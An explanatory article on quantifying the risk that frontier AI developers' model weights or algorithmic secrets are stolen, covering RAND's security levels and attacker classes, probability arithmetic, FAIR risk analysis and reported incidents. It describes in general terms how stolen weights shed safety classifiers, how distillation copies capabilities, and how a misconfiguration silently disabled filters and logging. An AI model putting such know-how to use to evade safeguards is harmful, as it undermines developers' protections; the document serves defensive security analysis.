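# Estimating the Probability That an AI Developer's Model Weights or Secrets Are Stolen

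## The event, the attackers and the period being estimated

Quantitative cyber risk models estimate how likely a computer intrusion is within a stated period and how much it would cost. For an AI developer, they estimate the chance that somebody steals the company's most valuable files or know-how, and the damage that would follow. Most of the concern is about developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. These developers include the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

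Public cases are scarce. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, or arguably two, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral. That is too few to estimate a yearly probability directly, so analysts have to define the event exactly, then estimate the components of its probability and combine them.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

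A large language model has an architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until those calculations give useful output. Training accounts for nearly all the expense. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with less than half a cent to produce about 750 words with a finished model. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training but still needs the architecture and computers to run the model. Many employees have to know the architecture, and others may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

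A stolen copy also lacks the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of a newly published company document. Fable 5 is on general sale and runs behind a broader set of classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests) than Mythos 5, which is available only to invited organisations. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without the classifiers for either.

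Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which helps the defender. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes take 23 days to leave a data centre, so a cap on outgoing traffic can make a theft slow enough to notice. But customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour, so the developer can't simply disconnect the machines that hold it.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds them scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. A cap on outgoing traffic would not prevent this. The study gives secrets their own five-step scale of protection, which relies mainly on compartmentalisation,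 so that few people know the whole of anything. Because the routes and defences differ from those for weights, the chance of losing a secret needs its own estimate. That chance could be high even at a company whose weights are fairly safe.

### Attackers and security levels

An operation is one organised attempt to steal weights or secrets. RAND sorts operations into five classes, the operational capacities OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system meets a level if it can likely stop operations of the matching class.

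| Operational capacity | Examples | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | One capable individual | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | One capable individual | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
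| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | The few most important operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

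The classes describe operations rather than actors, so one state can appear in two rows. The institutions in the OC4 row can carry out more than 100 such operations a year across all their targets, while even the most advanced states rarely launch OC5 operations. The budgets also need careful reading, because a state that already has tools and access spends little to reuse them. RAND therefore counts existing infrastructure in its classes, along with money and staff.

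The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible passwords. At SL2 the company keeps the weights on servers rather than personal devices and adds outside security reviews, but the threat model omits insiders. At SL3 authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the company runs an insider threat programme and two independent layers of security. At SL4 the company isolates the weight storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. RAND's definitions use the word "likely", which an analyst has to convert into a probability before using it in a calculation.

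RAND also scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for each class of operation, on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores are not probabilities of theft, because RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company at about SL1 and counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even when several steps remained. Experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most here, than about OC1 to OC3.

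### What counts as a theft

An estimate that "a theft at a frontier developer" has a 10% chance of happening each year is unclear unless it specifies what is stolen. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and could use Mythos Preview, then under restricted release, for about two weeks. They reached no weights, according to ai.rud.is. Both incidents were breaches, but only the OpenAI intruder took secrets, and neither incident was a theft of weights.

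The estimate also needs to specify which asset is stolen. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August document, mentions an internal model called Model 2 that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. The theft of Model 2 would have different consequences from the theft of a superseded model, and perhaps a different probability.

For weights, the natural event to estimate is an unauthorised party obtaining a copy it can run. Whether the copy is usable matters more than whether it is complete. Half the layers of a network are of little use on their own, and a full copy is worthless while it is encrypted and the thief has no key. A compressed copy that answers slightly worse than the original may be nearly as useful.

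Insiders are hard to classify. RAND puts the disgruntled employee in OC3, but it also lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates as methods of attack, and states use all three. An engineer who copies the weights for a foreign intelligence service is both an insider and part of a state operation. An analyst who estimates insider and state theft separately has to decide which estimate should include this engineer, to avoid counting the same theft twice.

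A developer can also copy a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

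Sources differ on whether distillation counts as theft. If it does, and the agencies are right, the event is already happening and its annual probability for the industry is close to 100%. If it doesn't, the agencies' warning is mainly evidence of motive. RAND's study of weights covers "mimicry" and includes distillation among its 38 methods, so an estimate built directly on that list would combine distillation with theft of the weights themselves.

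There are good reasons to keep distillation separate from theft. Distillation produces a different model, which its maker still has to pay to train, and it can partly succeed. A developer defends against it by monitoring accounts and altering outputs, not by guarding storage. Distillation still needs a definition of success. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. Both criteria are measurable, which is not true of most definitions of "theft" in this field.

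A theft can also go unnoticed, or the company may notice it but not announce it. In the April 2026 incident, Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the contractors had been able to reach the model for about two weeks. A fault can also leave a company without evidence. For eleven months ending in April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the biological-weapons filters on traffic from its feedback vendors, along with the log of what the filters would have caught. That failure did not involve stolen weights, but the same kind of fault in a weight-security control would hide a theft.

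States probably carry out many more thefts than become public. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The annual probability of theft should therefore cover all thefts, detected or not. Inferring that probability from announced thefts is a separate statistical problem.

### From one operation to a year

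A hypothetical developer faces four serious state operations a year, each with a 10% chance of ending in the theft of its weights. These figures are invented for illustration.

The developer survives any one operation with probability 0.9. If the operations are independent, it survives all four with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, so the chance of at least one theft is 34.4%. For n operations, each with per-operation success probability p:

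annual probability of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The four chances add up to 0.4, the expected number of thefts in a year. This is higher than the chance of at least one theft because some years would bring two or more.

Nobody knows in advance that a year will bring exactly four operations. The usual remedy is to treat four as an average, written λ, and to let the actual number vary according to the Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate. The probability of exactly n operations is then e^(−λ) λ^n / n!. Multiplying this by (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n of them fail, and summing over every possible n gives the chance of a year without theft:

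Σ [e^(−λ) λ^n / n!] (1 − p)^n = e^(−λ) × e^(λ(1 − p)) = e^(−λp)

The annual probability of theft is the remainder:

annual probability of theft = 1 − e^(−λp)

With the illustrative λ = 4 and p = 0.10, this comes to 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. That is slightly below 34.4% because the number of operations varies, and some years may have few or none.

The formula depends only on the product λp. Forty operations a year, each with a 1% chance of success, would give the same 33%, so two analysts can agree on the annual figure while disagreeing about the attackers and the defences, and therefore about what to do.

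The length of the period affects the probability through λ. With the same illustrative figures, the chance of theft is about 10% over three months and 70% over three years, so a probability given without a period is ambiguous. Someone who cares about a model only until competitors catch up might want the short figure, while a government worried about a lasting danger might want the long one.

To include another group of attackers, multiply its number of operations a year by the chance that each succeeds, and add the result to the sum. If the invented developer also faced 20 criminal operations a year, each with a 1% chance of success (also an illustrative figure), the sum would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The annual probability would rise from 33% for theft by a state to 45% for theft by either a state or criminals.

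Both formulas assume that the operations succeed or fail independently. If all four operations in the example instead relied on the same flaw, and so succeeded or failed together, the annual probability would be 10%. That is less than a third of the figure under independence, even though each operation's chance of success is the same.

### Security at OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has studied both developers' security, said they were "not even fully" at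 that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Other accounts of the same story differ slightly. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below SL3, while EconoTimes, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), also places them "at or just below" that level and adds that the grade applies to the companies, not to individual models. The grade is therefore less useful for an event defined in terms of a single model, since a company may guard its newest weights more closely than the rest.

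Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to judging whether a company is at SL3 or just short of it. An outsider can't easily tell the two apart and could err in either direction, because both weaknesses and controls can be hidden. The objection matters much less for state attackers, where Anthropic's own account matches the reviewers' conclusion.

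Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a standard in the company's own policy, separate from RAND's SL3. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August 2026 risk report, ASL-3 protection is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together novel zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of protecting against such attackers.

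Differences in how the standards treat insiders may explain part of the dispute over SL3. RAND defines SL3 to include protection against insider threats. According to the version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until a revision in May 2025, which widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, depending on how many real insiders count as sophisticated. The annual probability of theft should still include attackers that a security standard excludes, so the exclusion is a reason to set p higher for the state operations in the running example.

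The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for access, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, so an outsider cannot turn the list into a value for p. The report also gives reasons to expect the risk to grow. New data centres with uneven security widen the attack surface, and attackers gain from better models faster than defences mature. Defences against distillation also add to the risk, because they make imitation more expensive and stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

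## What the five security levels imply as probabilities

To turn a security level into an annual probability of theft, an analyst needs p, the chance that a single operation succeeds. RAND does not give a value for p. It defines an SL1 system as one that "can likely thwart" amateur attempts. At SL2 and SL4, the system can likely thwart "most" operations of the matching class. At SL5, it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them, which is a still weaker claim.

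"Most" is a weak requirement, since a system that stops 51 of every 100 operations stops most of them. If the hypothetical developer faces four state operations a year, its annual probability of theft is 93% with p at 49% and 19% with p at 5%. These figures are illustrative, but a developer in either position could claim to meet SL4 as worded.

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, its members Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. This is stricter than the earlier definition, which said "most" such operations, but it doesn't give a probability either. Their standard also protects research, inputs and outputs, and covers sabotage as well as theft, so a failure of their SL5 may not involve theft.

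### How experts scored the attacks

The 2024 study scores the feasibility of attack methods from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which is the closest it comes to giving probabilities. RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government or the security industry. RAND asked the experts for scores, showed them a tentative set, collected corrections, and then held workshops where they could argue with one another.

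Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score could therefore reflect wide agreement or just a lack of attention. Some experts also gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers could not calculate a true average. The published score, which has no range, is the researchers' own judgement of where the views clustered. RAND calls this a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

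The researchers threw out opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method it had already used several times. Although sensible, this probably raised the scores, because the public record can show that an attack is feasible but almost never that it is infeasible. However, RAND warns that the scores may be too low, since capable states presumably have methods that the experts had never heard of.

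RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. If an attack scored above 1 for a class of operation, RAND put the defences against it in the lowest level that had to stop that class. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards. A rough ordering is enough for this sorting, but it doesn't show how much each defence lowers the chance of theft.

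### Why the scores don't multiply

RAND asked its experts to score, roughly, the likelihood that a single operation of a given class can carry out the attack in the real world. The scores assume that the target has only SL1 security, except that a score for an attack on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, assumes the target has that defence.

An attack method counts as successful if it helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs several other methods to finish the theft. A flaw that only lets the attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count.

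Assigning a percentage to each score and multiplying along a single chain of steps can understate the risk of theft, because an attacker may have several routes to the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 3 means 50% and that a theft takes three steps, each with a score of 3. The chance of success by that route is 12.5%, but an attacker with five such routes, all independent, would have a 49% chance of getting through at least one. RAND points out that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, and that spending on one defence doesn't make up for a gap in another.

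The steps in a chain also overlap. Each score already covers whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it (including any earlier attack this depends on), and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so multiplying the scores would count shared prerequisites twice. Multiplying the result by a number of operations could also count the attacker's willingness twice, because willingness affects the number of operations too.

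Each score describes whichever actor in the class is best at that attack. In OC3, that could be an employee for one step and a criminal gang for the next, so a chain of OC3 scores may describe an attacker that doesn't exist.

Even without these problems, the answer would apply to developers at SL1, not to those at higher levels. Developers move beyond SL1 to make these attacks harder, and the scores do not show how much harder they become at SL3 or SL4.

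### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' views converged for OC1 to OC3 but varied more for OC4 and OC5. They disagreed little about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or stolen passwords, and much more about attacks involving physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Opinions varied especially on access to zero-days at scale and on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Most experts agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large.

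RAND found the same pattern when it asked experts about defences. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. An OC5 operation against an SL3 developer would therefore usually fail according to the first group and almost always succeed according to the second, so a "center of mass" estimate of p might be a value that no expert believes.

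The levels also leave out most of the combinations an analyst needs. Each definition covers one class of attacker against one level of protection, but real attackers don't limit themselves to targets at their own level. Asher Brass addressed one missing case in a comment on the forum LessWrong, saying that if AI companies reach only SL4, OC5 attackers should be expected to steal the weights once they make this a top priority. "Expected" suggests that p is above 50%, but only for a state that has decided to try. A developer that reaches only SL3 is in a similar position against OC4. The definitions imply that it can't be relied on to stop most OC4 operations, but they don't establish whether p is 20% or 90%.

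### Two attempts to supply a number

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) applies the same probability threshold to all five levels, including SL5, where RAND had weakened its wording. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. To meet a given level, a developer must have a 95% probability of defending against an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal frontier weights in under two months. By this standard, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024, assuming that about 1,000 of their employees could interact with the weights.

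A participant in a 2024 online discussion read SL5 differently, as implying that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights in two years. By "top priority" he or she meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. A second participant thought even 80% was impossible, but had taken the phrase to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities overall, on a par with its own survival. After the first participant clarified this, the second still doubted that anyone could protect a file in use for two years against such an attack.

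Comparing the two readings requires converting them to the same period. Suppose the attacker makes an independent attempt every two months. Under Dean's definition, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, over a year, and 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, over two years. The same arithmetic in reverse converts the forum reading to shorter periods.

| Reading | Chance of theft in two months | In one year | In two years |
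| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dean: 95% success against each attempt | 5% | 26% | 46% |
| Forum reading: 80% success over two years | 1.8% | 11% | 20% |
| Forum reading: 90% success over two years | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

So 95% sounds stricter than 80 or 90%, but over equal periods it allows roughly three to six times the risk.

That comparison depends heavily on the two-month windows being independent, which is doubtful. An OC5 operation can last for years, so successive windows may involve the same attackers working against the same defences. If the defences would either hold in every window or fail in all of them, the chance of theft over two years is 5%, the same as for one window. If success in one window always ruled out success in the others, the twelve chances would add up to 60%. The forum reading's 10 to 20% lies between these limits, so both definitions could be true of the same system.

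The number of attempts matters as much as the length of the period. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of theft, whether they happen in one month or over ten years. Several states could attack at once, and Dean's 95% applies to each attempt separately.

The two-month limit also excludes slow thefts. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 0.35 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights out of a data centre takes 66 days. If nobody noticed, the developer could pass Dean's test for this route and still lose the weights in the tenth week. RAND allows a year for an OC4 operation and several years for OC5, so these levels are meant to cover patient attackers.

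### What a usable definition must state

An analyst can use a security level in a calculation only if its definition specifies the attacker, the asset, what counts as success, the period and the probability. It must also be clear whether the probability applies to one operation or to all operations in the period combined.

For example, a definition might require that OC4 attackers have at most a 10% total chance of obtaining a usable copy of the developer's newest model within twelve months, assuming they launch four operations. The figures are again illustrative. If the operations are independent and equally likely to succeed, each can have at most a 2.6% chance of success. The developer in the running example, with its invented p of 10%, would then fail the standard because its annual probability of theft is 34%. If all four operations succeeded or failed together, the annual probability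 would be 10% and the same developer would just pass. It is therefore better to set the limit for the whole period and leave the analyst to work out how the operations depend on each other.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the words instead of setting a numerical threshold. It is hard to show that a company's p is 2.6% and not 10%, and a precise threshold could suggest that somebody has measured it. RAND offered its levels as rough benchmarks to inform security teams, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. "Likely" is adequate for deciding what to build next. But an annual probability requires a number, and if the definition doesn't give one, each analyst will choose a different one, perhaps without saying so.

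### The levels for algorithmic secrets

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic secrets, without assigning probabilities to them. They kept the 2024 wording of "likely thwart" for levels up to ISL4 and "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" for ISL5. They cite Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach, but chose a qualitative one for their own framework.

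The experts' scores are even harder to read as probabilities. According to the methods chapter, the twenty experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined these and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. (Another chapter describes the experts as rating attacks directly on the five-point scale.) A score built from yes-or-no answers mainly measures agreement. If all twenty experts thought an attack had a 60% chance of working and answered yes, it would presumably get the same top score as an attack they all considered certain to work.

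The study improves on the earlier one by having the experts rate the defences as well. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This accounts for the defender's actual protection, which the 2024 scores left out, but it produces a gap between two ratings rather than a probability of theft. As with weights, the experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels. At higher levels, those with a background in intelligence mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost.

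A successful theft is also harder to define for secrets, because a thief can take some and miss others. At ISL4, cryptographic barriers between compartments should limit a planted employee to one area of research. If that employee passes on everything in the area, the developer has lost secrets even though the barriers worked as designed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not specify how much must leak before an operation counts as a success.

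Dean requires a 95% probability that the developer loses no more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of the past month's insights. One kilobyte is about 160 words of plain text. In principle, someone could count the losses above this limit, but they would have to rank the company's ideas by usefulness every month and then find out which had leaked. If an attacker made an independent attempt each month, with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit each time, the chance of at least one such loss in a year would be 46%.

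Insiders make even the 95% hard to reach. Dean assumes that 0.5% of the leading American developer's staff with access to important secrets are leaking them to the other side, rising to 1% in 2026. He expects the company to cut the number of people with such access to about 200 during 2027. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of being a spy or under coercion, the chance of at least one would be 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to limit access to five people. Dean considers the top security level for secrets almost impossible to reach while a spy or coerced employee is in place.

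## Factor Analysis of Information Risk applied to the theft of a model

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a standard way to split the number of operations a year (λ), the chance that each one succeeds (p) and the cost of a theft into smaller quantities that may be easier to estimate. The analyst then combines the estimates. Like RAND's security levels, FAIR does not supply values for λ or p. According to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, banks use FAIR more often than any other approach to quantify cyber threats.

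### Origins and current editions

Tucker's *FAIR Standards Update* credits Jack Jones with creating FAIR. The Open Group, an industry consortium, turned it into two standards: a taxonomy of risk factors, published in 2009, and a companion on methods of analysis, published in 2013. The current editions, both from November 2021, are The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* and *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*. The FAIR Institute, a separate body whose standards committee Jones chairs, issued its own version 3.0, *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model*, in January 2025.

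Some of the names have changed, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The Open Group calls the chance that an attack succeeds "vulnerability" and accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym. The Institute now uses only "susceptibility", which avoids confusion with the usual security meaning of "vulnerability", a flaw in a system. It has also replaced "difficulty" with "resistance strength", which some older texts call "control strength".

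Before the 2020 revision of Open FAIR, analysts entered a separate confidence level for their most likely value. According to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), they now express that confidence by choosing a probability distribution, which can be of any kind.

### From contact to theft

FAIR defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The frequency half has seven factors, which apply to weight theft as follows.

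| Factor | Meaning for weight theft | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss event frequency | Successful thefts | Number a year, or a probability for the year |
| Threat event frequency | Operations against the weights | Number a year |
| Contact frequency | Occasions when an attacker is in a position to act | Number a year |
| Probability of action | Chance that an attacker in position goes ahead | 0 to 100% |
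| Susceptibility | Chance that an operation succeeds | 0 to 100% |
| Threat capability | The attacker's rank among attackers | Percentile |
| Resistance strength | The highest-ranked attacker the controls can stop | Percentile |

Three formulas connect them:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

susceptibility = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

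Threat event frequency is λ and susceptibility is p. With the illustrative figures of four operations a year and a 10% chance of success, the loss event frequency is 0.4 thefts a year. The FAIR Institute treats one event in 20 years as equivalent to a 5% chance in the next twelve months. That shortcut is accurate for rare events, but here it would give 40% when the correct figure is 33%.

Contact means that the attacker can act against the asset, physically or over a network. If states made contact eight times a year and acted half the time (illustrative figures again), there would be four operations a year. The probability of action depends on how valuable the attacker thinks the asset is, how much effort the attack seems to need, and how likely the attacker is to be caught and face consequences.

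This split suits opportunistic crime, where a burglar passes many houses and tries a few. It is less useful for a state that decides to steal a particular model and then spends months getting into position. The state decides to act before it makes contact, so the probability of action is close to 100% and the analyst might as well estimate the number of operations directly. FAIR allows this, since both organisations tell analysts to work at whatever level of the tree has the best data, and the Open Group recommends starting at the top and going down only if necessary.

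There is almost no data on weight theft at the top level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count the Meta and Mistral leaks. The Open Group concedes that FAIR can't make up for missing data when events are rare, but adds that the absence of events is some evidence. The analyst therefore has to go down at least one level and estimate λ and p separately.

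Both estimates have to use the same definition of an operation. Suppose only one of the four illustrative operations reaches the developer's internal network. An analyst who counts only operations that get that far has one a year, with a 40% chance of success. An analyst who counts every operation from the first phishing email has four a year, each with a 10% chance. Both get 0.4 thefts a year, but multiplying the first analyst's 40% by the second's four operations would give 1.6.

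An analyst can estimate susceptibility from records, as the fraction of past operations that succeeded, or by comparing the attackers' capability with the controls' resistance. For the comparison, the analyst ranks attackers from least to most capable and places the controls on the same scale. In the Open Group's example, a password resists attackers up to the 80th percentile but faces a group at around the 90th. Since both positions are uncertain, the analyst gives each a range, repeatedly draws a random value from each, and counts how often the attacker's value is higher.

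### Primary and secondary loss

FAIR divides losses into six forms. Productivity loss is income or output that the organisation can no longer produce. Response costs cover investigators, lawyers and public relations, and replacement costs cover restoring the asset. The others are fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage.

Any of the six can be primary, meaning that it follows directly from the event, or secondary, meaning that it comes from the reactions of outsiders such as customers, regulators and investors. Secondary losses don't always happen, so the analyst multiplies them by the chance that a primary loss provokes a reaction:

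average loss per theft = average primary loss + (chance of a reaction × average secondary loss)

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it has nothing to replace and loses no productivity unless it shuts systems down to investigate. The main primary loss is the cost of responding to the theft. Most of the damage to the company would probably be to its competitive position. The Open Group notes that when someone steals a trade secret, this damage develops over a long time and may never happen.

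### Ranges and simulation

The Open Group expects an analyst to give each uncertain factor a minimum, a most likely value (the mode) and a maximum. A common way to turn these into a distribution is PERT, named after a project-planning technique from 1958, the program evaluation and review technique. Its mean is:

mean = (min + 4 × mode + max) / 6

PERT is a stretched beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. To draw a value, the computer takes a random number B from a beta distribution with these two shape parameters:

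α = 1 + 4 × (mode − min) / (max − min)

β = 1 + 4 × (max − mode) / (max − min)

The value drawn is min + (max − min) × B. Most draws fall fairly near the mode, and none fall outside the limits.

FAIR allows distributions other than PERT, though many people believe it requires PERT. The Open Group suggests a uniform distribution when the analyst knows only the minimum and maximum, and a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit, when a loss could be very large.

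Suppose the analyst in the running example isn't sure of either number. All of the following ranges are illustrative. The developer faces between 1 and 10 operations a year, most likely 4, and each has between a 2% and a 40% chance of success, most likely 10%. A Monte Carlo simulation then works as follows:

1. Draw a value of λ from the PERT distribution with minimum 1, mode 4 and maximum 10.
2. Draw a value of p from the PERT distribution with minimum 0.02, mode 0.10 and maximum 0.40.
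3. Calculate the annual probability of theft, 1 − e^(−λp), and record it.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results, then report their average and the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5%.

To estimate losses as well, the computer would draw the number of thefts in each simulated year from a Poisson distribution with mean λp, then draw a loss for each theft. The results would show how likely a year's total loss is to exceed any given amount.

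### What the simulation gives

The extremes of the ranges produce very different answers.

| Illustrative inputs | Operations a year | Chance of success | Annual probability of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at their lowest | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Both at their modes | 4 | 10% | 33% |
| Both at their highest | 10 | 40% | 98% |
| Only the number of operations varies | 1 to 10 | 10% | 10% to 63% |
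| Only the chance of success varies | 4 | 2% to 40% | 8% to 80% |

The simulation rarely draws two extreme values together, so 90% of its results fall between about 14% and 75%. Their average is about 42%, well above the 33% from the most likely inputs, because both input ranges extend further above the mode than below it, which raises the mean of λ to 4.5 and the mean of p to 13.7%. If the analyst has to give a single probability of theft for the coming year, it should be 42%, because the 33% does not reflect the analyst's belief that p is more likely to be far above 10% than far below it.

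The chance of success contributes more to the spread than the number of operations does. Its highest value is 20 times its lowest, compared with 10 times for the number of operations. Better evidence about the developer's defences would therefore narrow the result more than equally good evidence about how often states attack.

The range from 14% to 75% reflects what the analyst doesn't know about λ and p, so more simulation runs would not narrow it. Going from 10,000 runs to a million would only cut the random error in the average from about 0.2 percentage points to about 0.02. The Open Group makes the general point that results can't be more precise than the inputs.

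Such a wide range is useful for some decisions but not others. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" if more precision would not change what the decision-maker does. A board that would accept at most a 1% chance of theft a year already knows it has to improve security, but a board that would accept 30% can't tell from this range whether it has to.

PERT can also make the range too narrow. The Open Group asks analysts to choose a minimum that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below and a maximum that it has a 5% chance of exceeding, but PERT treats both as absolute limits. An analyst who followed the Open Group's rule and gave 40% as the maximum for p would believe there was a 5% chance that p was above 40%. The PERT distribution in the example gives that no chance, and it gives only about a 1% chance that p is above 30%. A tool that accepts 5th and 95th percentiles as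 inputs avoids the problem.

### Comparison with colour-coded matrices

Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, often coloured from green to red. The UK government's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

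In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Cox proposed a minimum test for such grids, which Enríquez (2025) quotes in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*. The test is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A grid can pass and still rank risks wrongly. Suppose a grid with two rows and two columns is divided at a 50% likelihood and a $100 million loss. It is red where both are high, green where both are low, and yellow elsewhere. Every red risk has an expected loss above $50 million and every green risk has one below $50 million, so the grid passes. But it ranks a 55% chance of losing $10 million, which is yellow and has an expected loss of $5.5 million, above a 45% chance of losing $90 million, which is green and has an expected loss of $40.5 million.

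Cox also warned that risk matrices can produce worse decisions than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events tend to be rarer. This is roughly the situation of a developer comparing weight theft, which is rare but severe, with everyday phishing.

Enríquez also cites Douglas Hubbard, whose book on measurement influenced the Open Group's guidance on estimates. Hubbard credits actuaries, wartime analysts and economists with bringing scientific methods to risk management, and thinks management consultants have done more harm than good. Enríquez complains that heat maps and checklists are now spreading to AI, a field whose engineers already measure uncertainty numerically.

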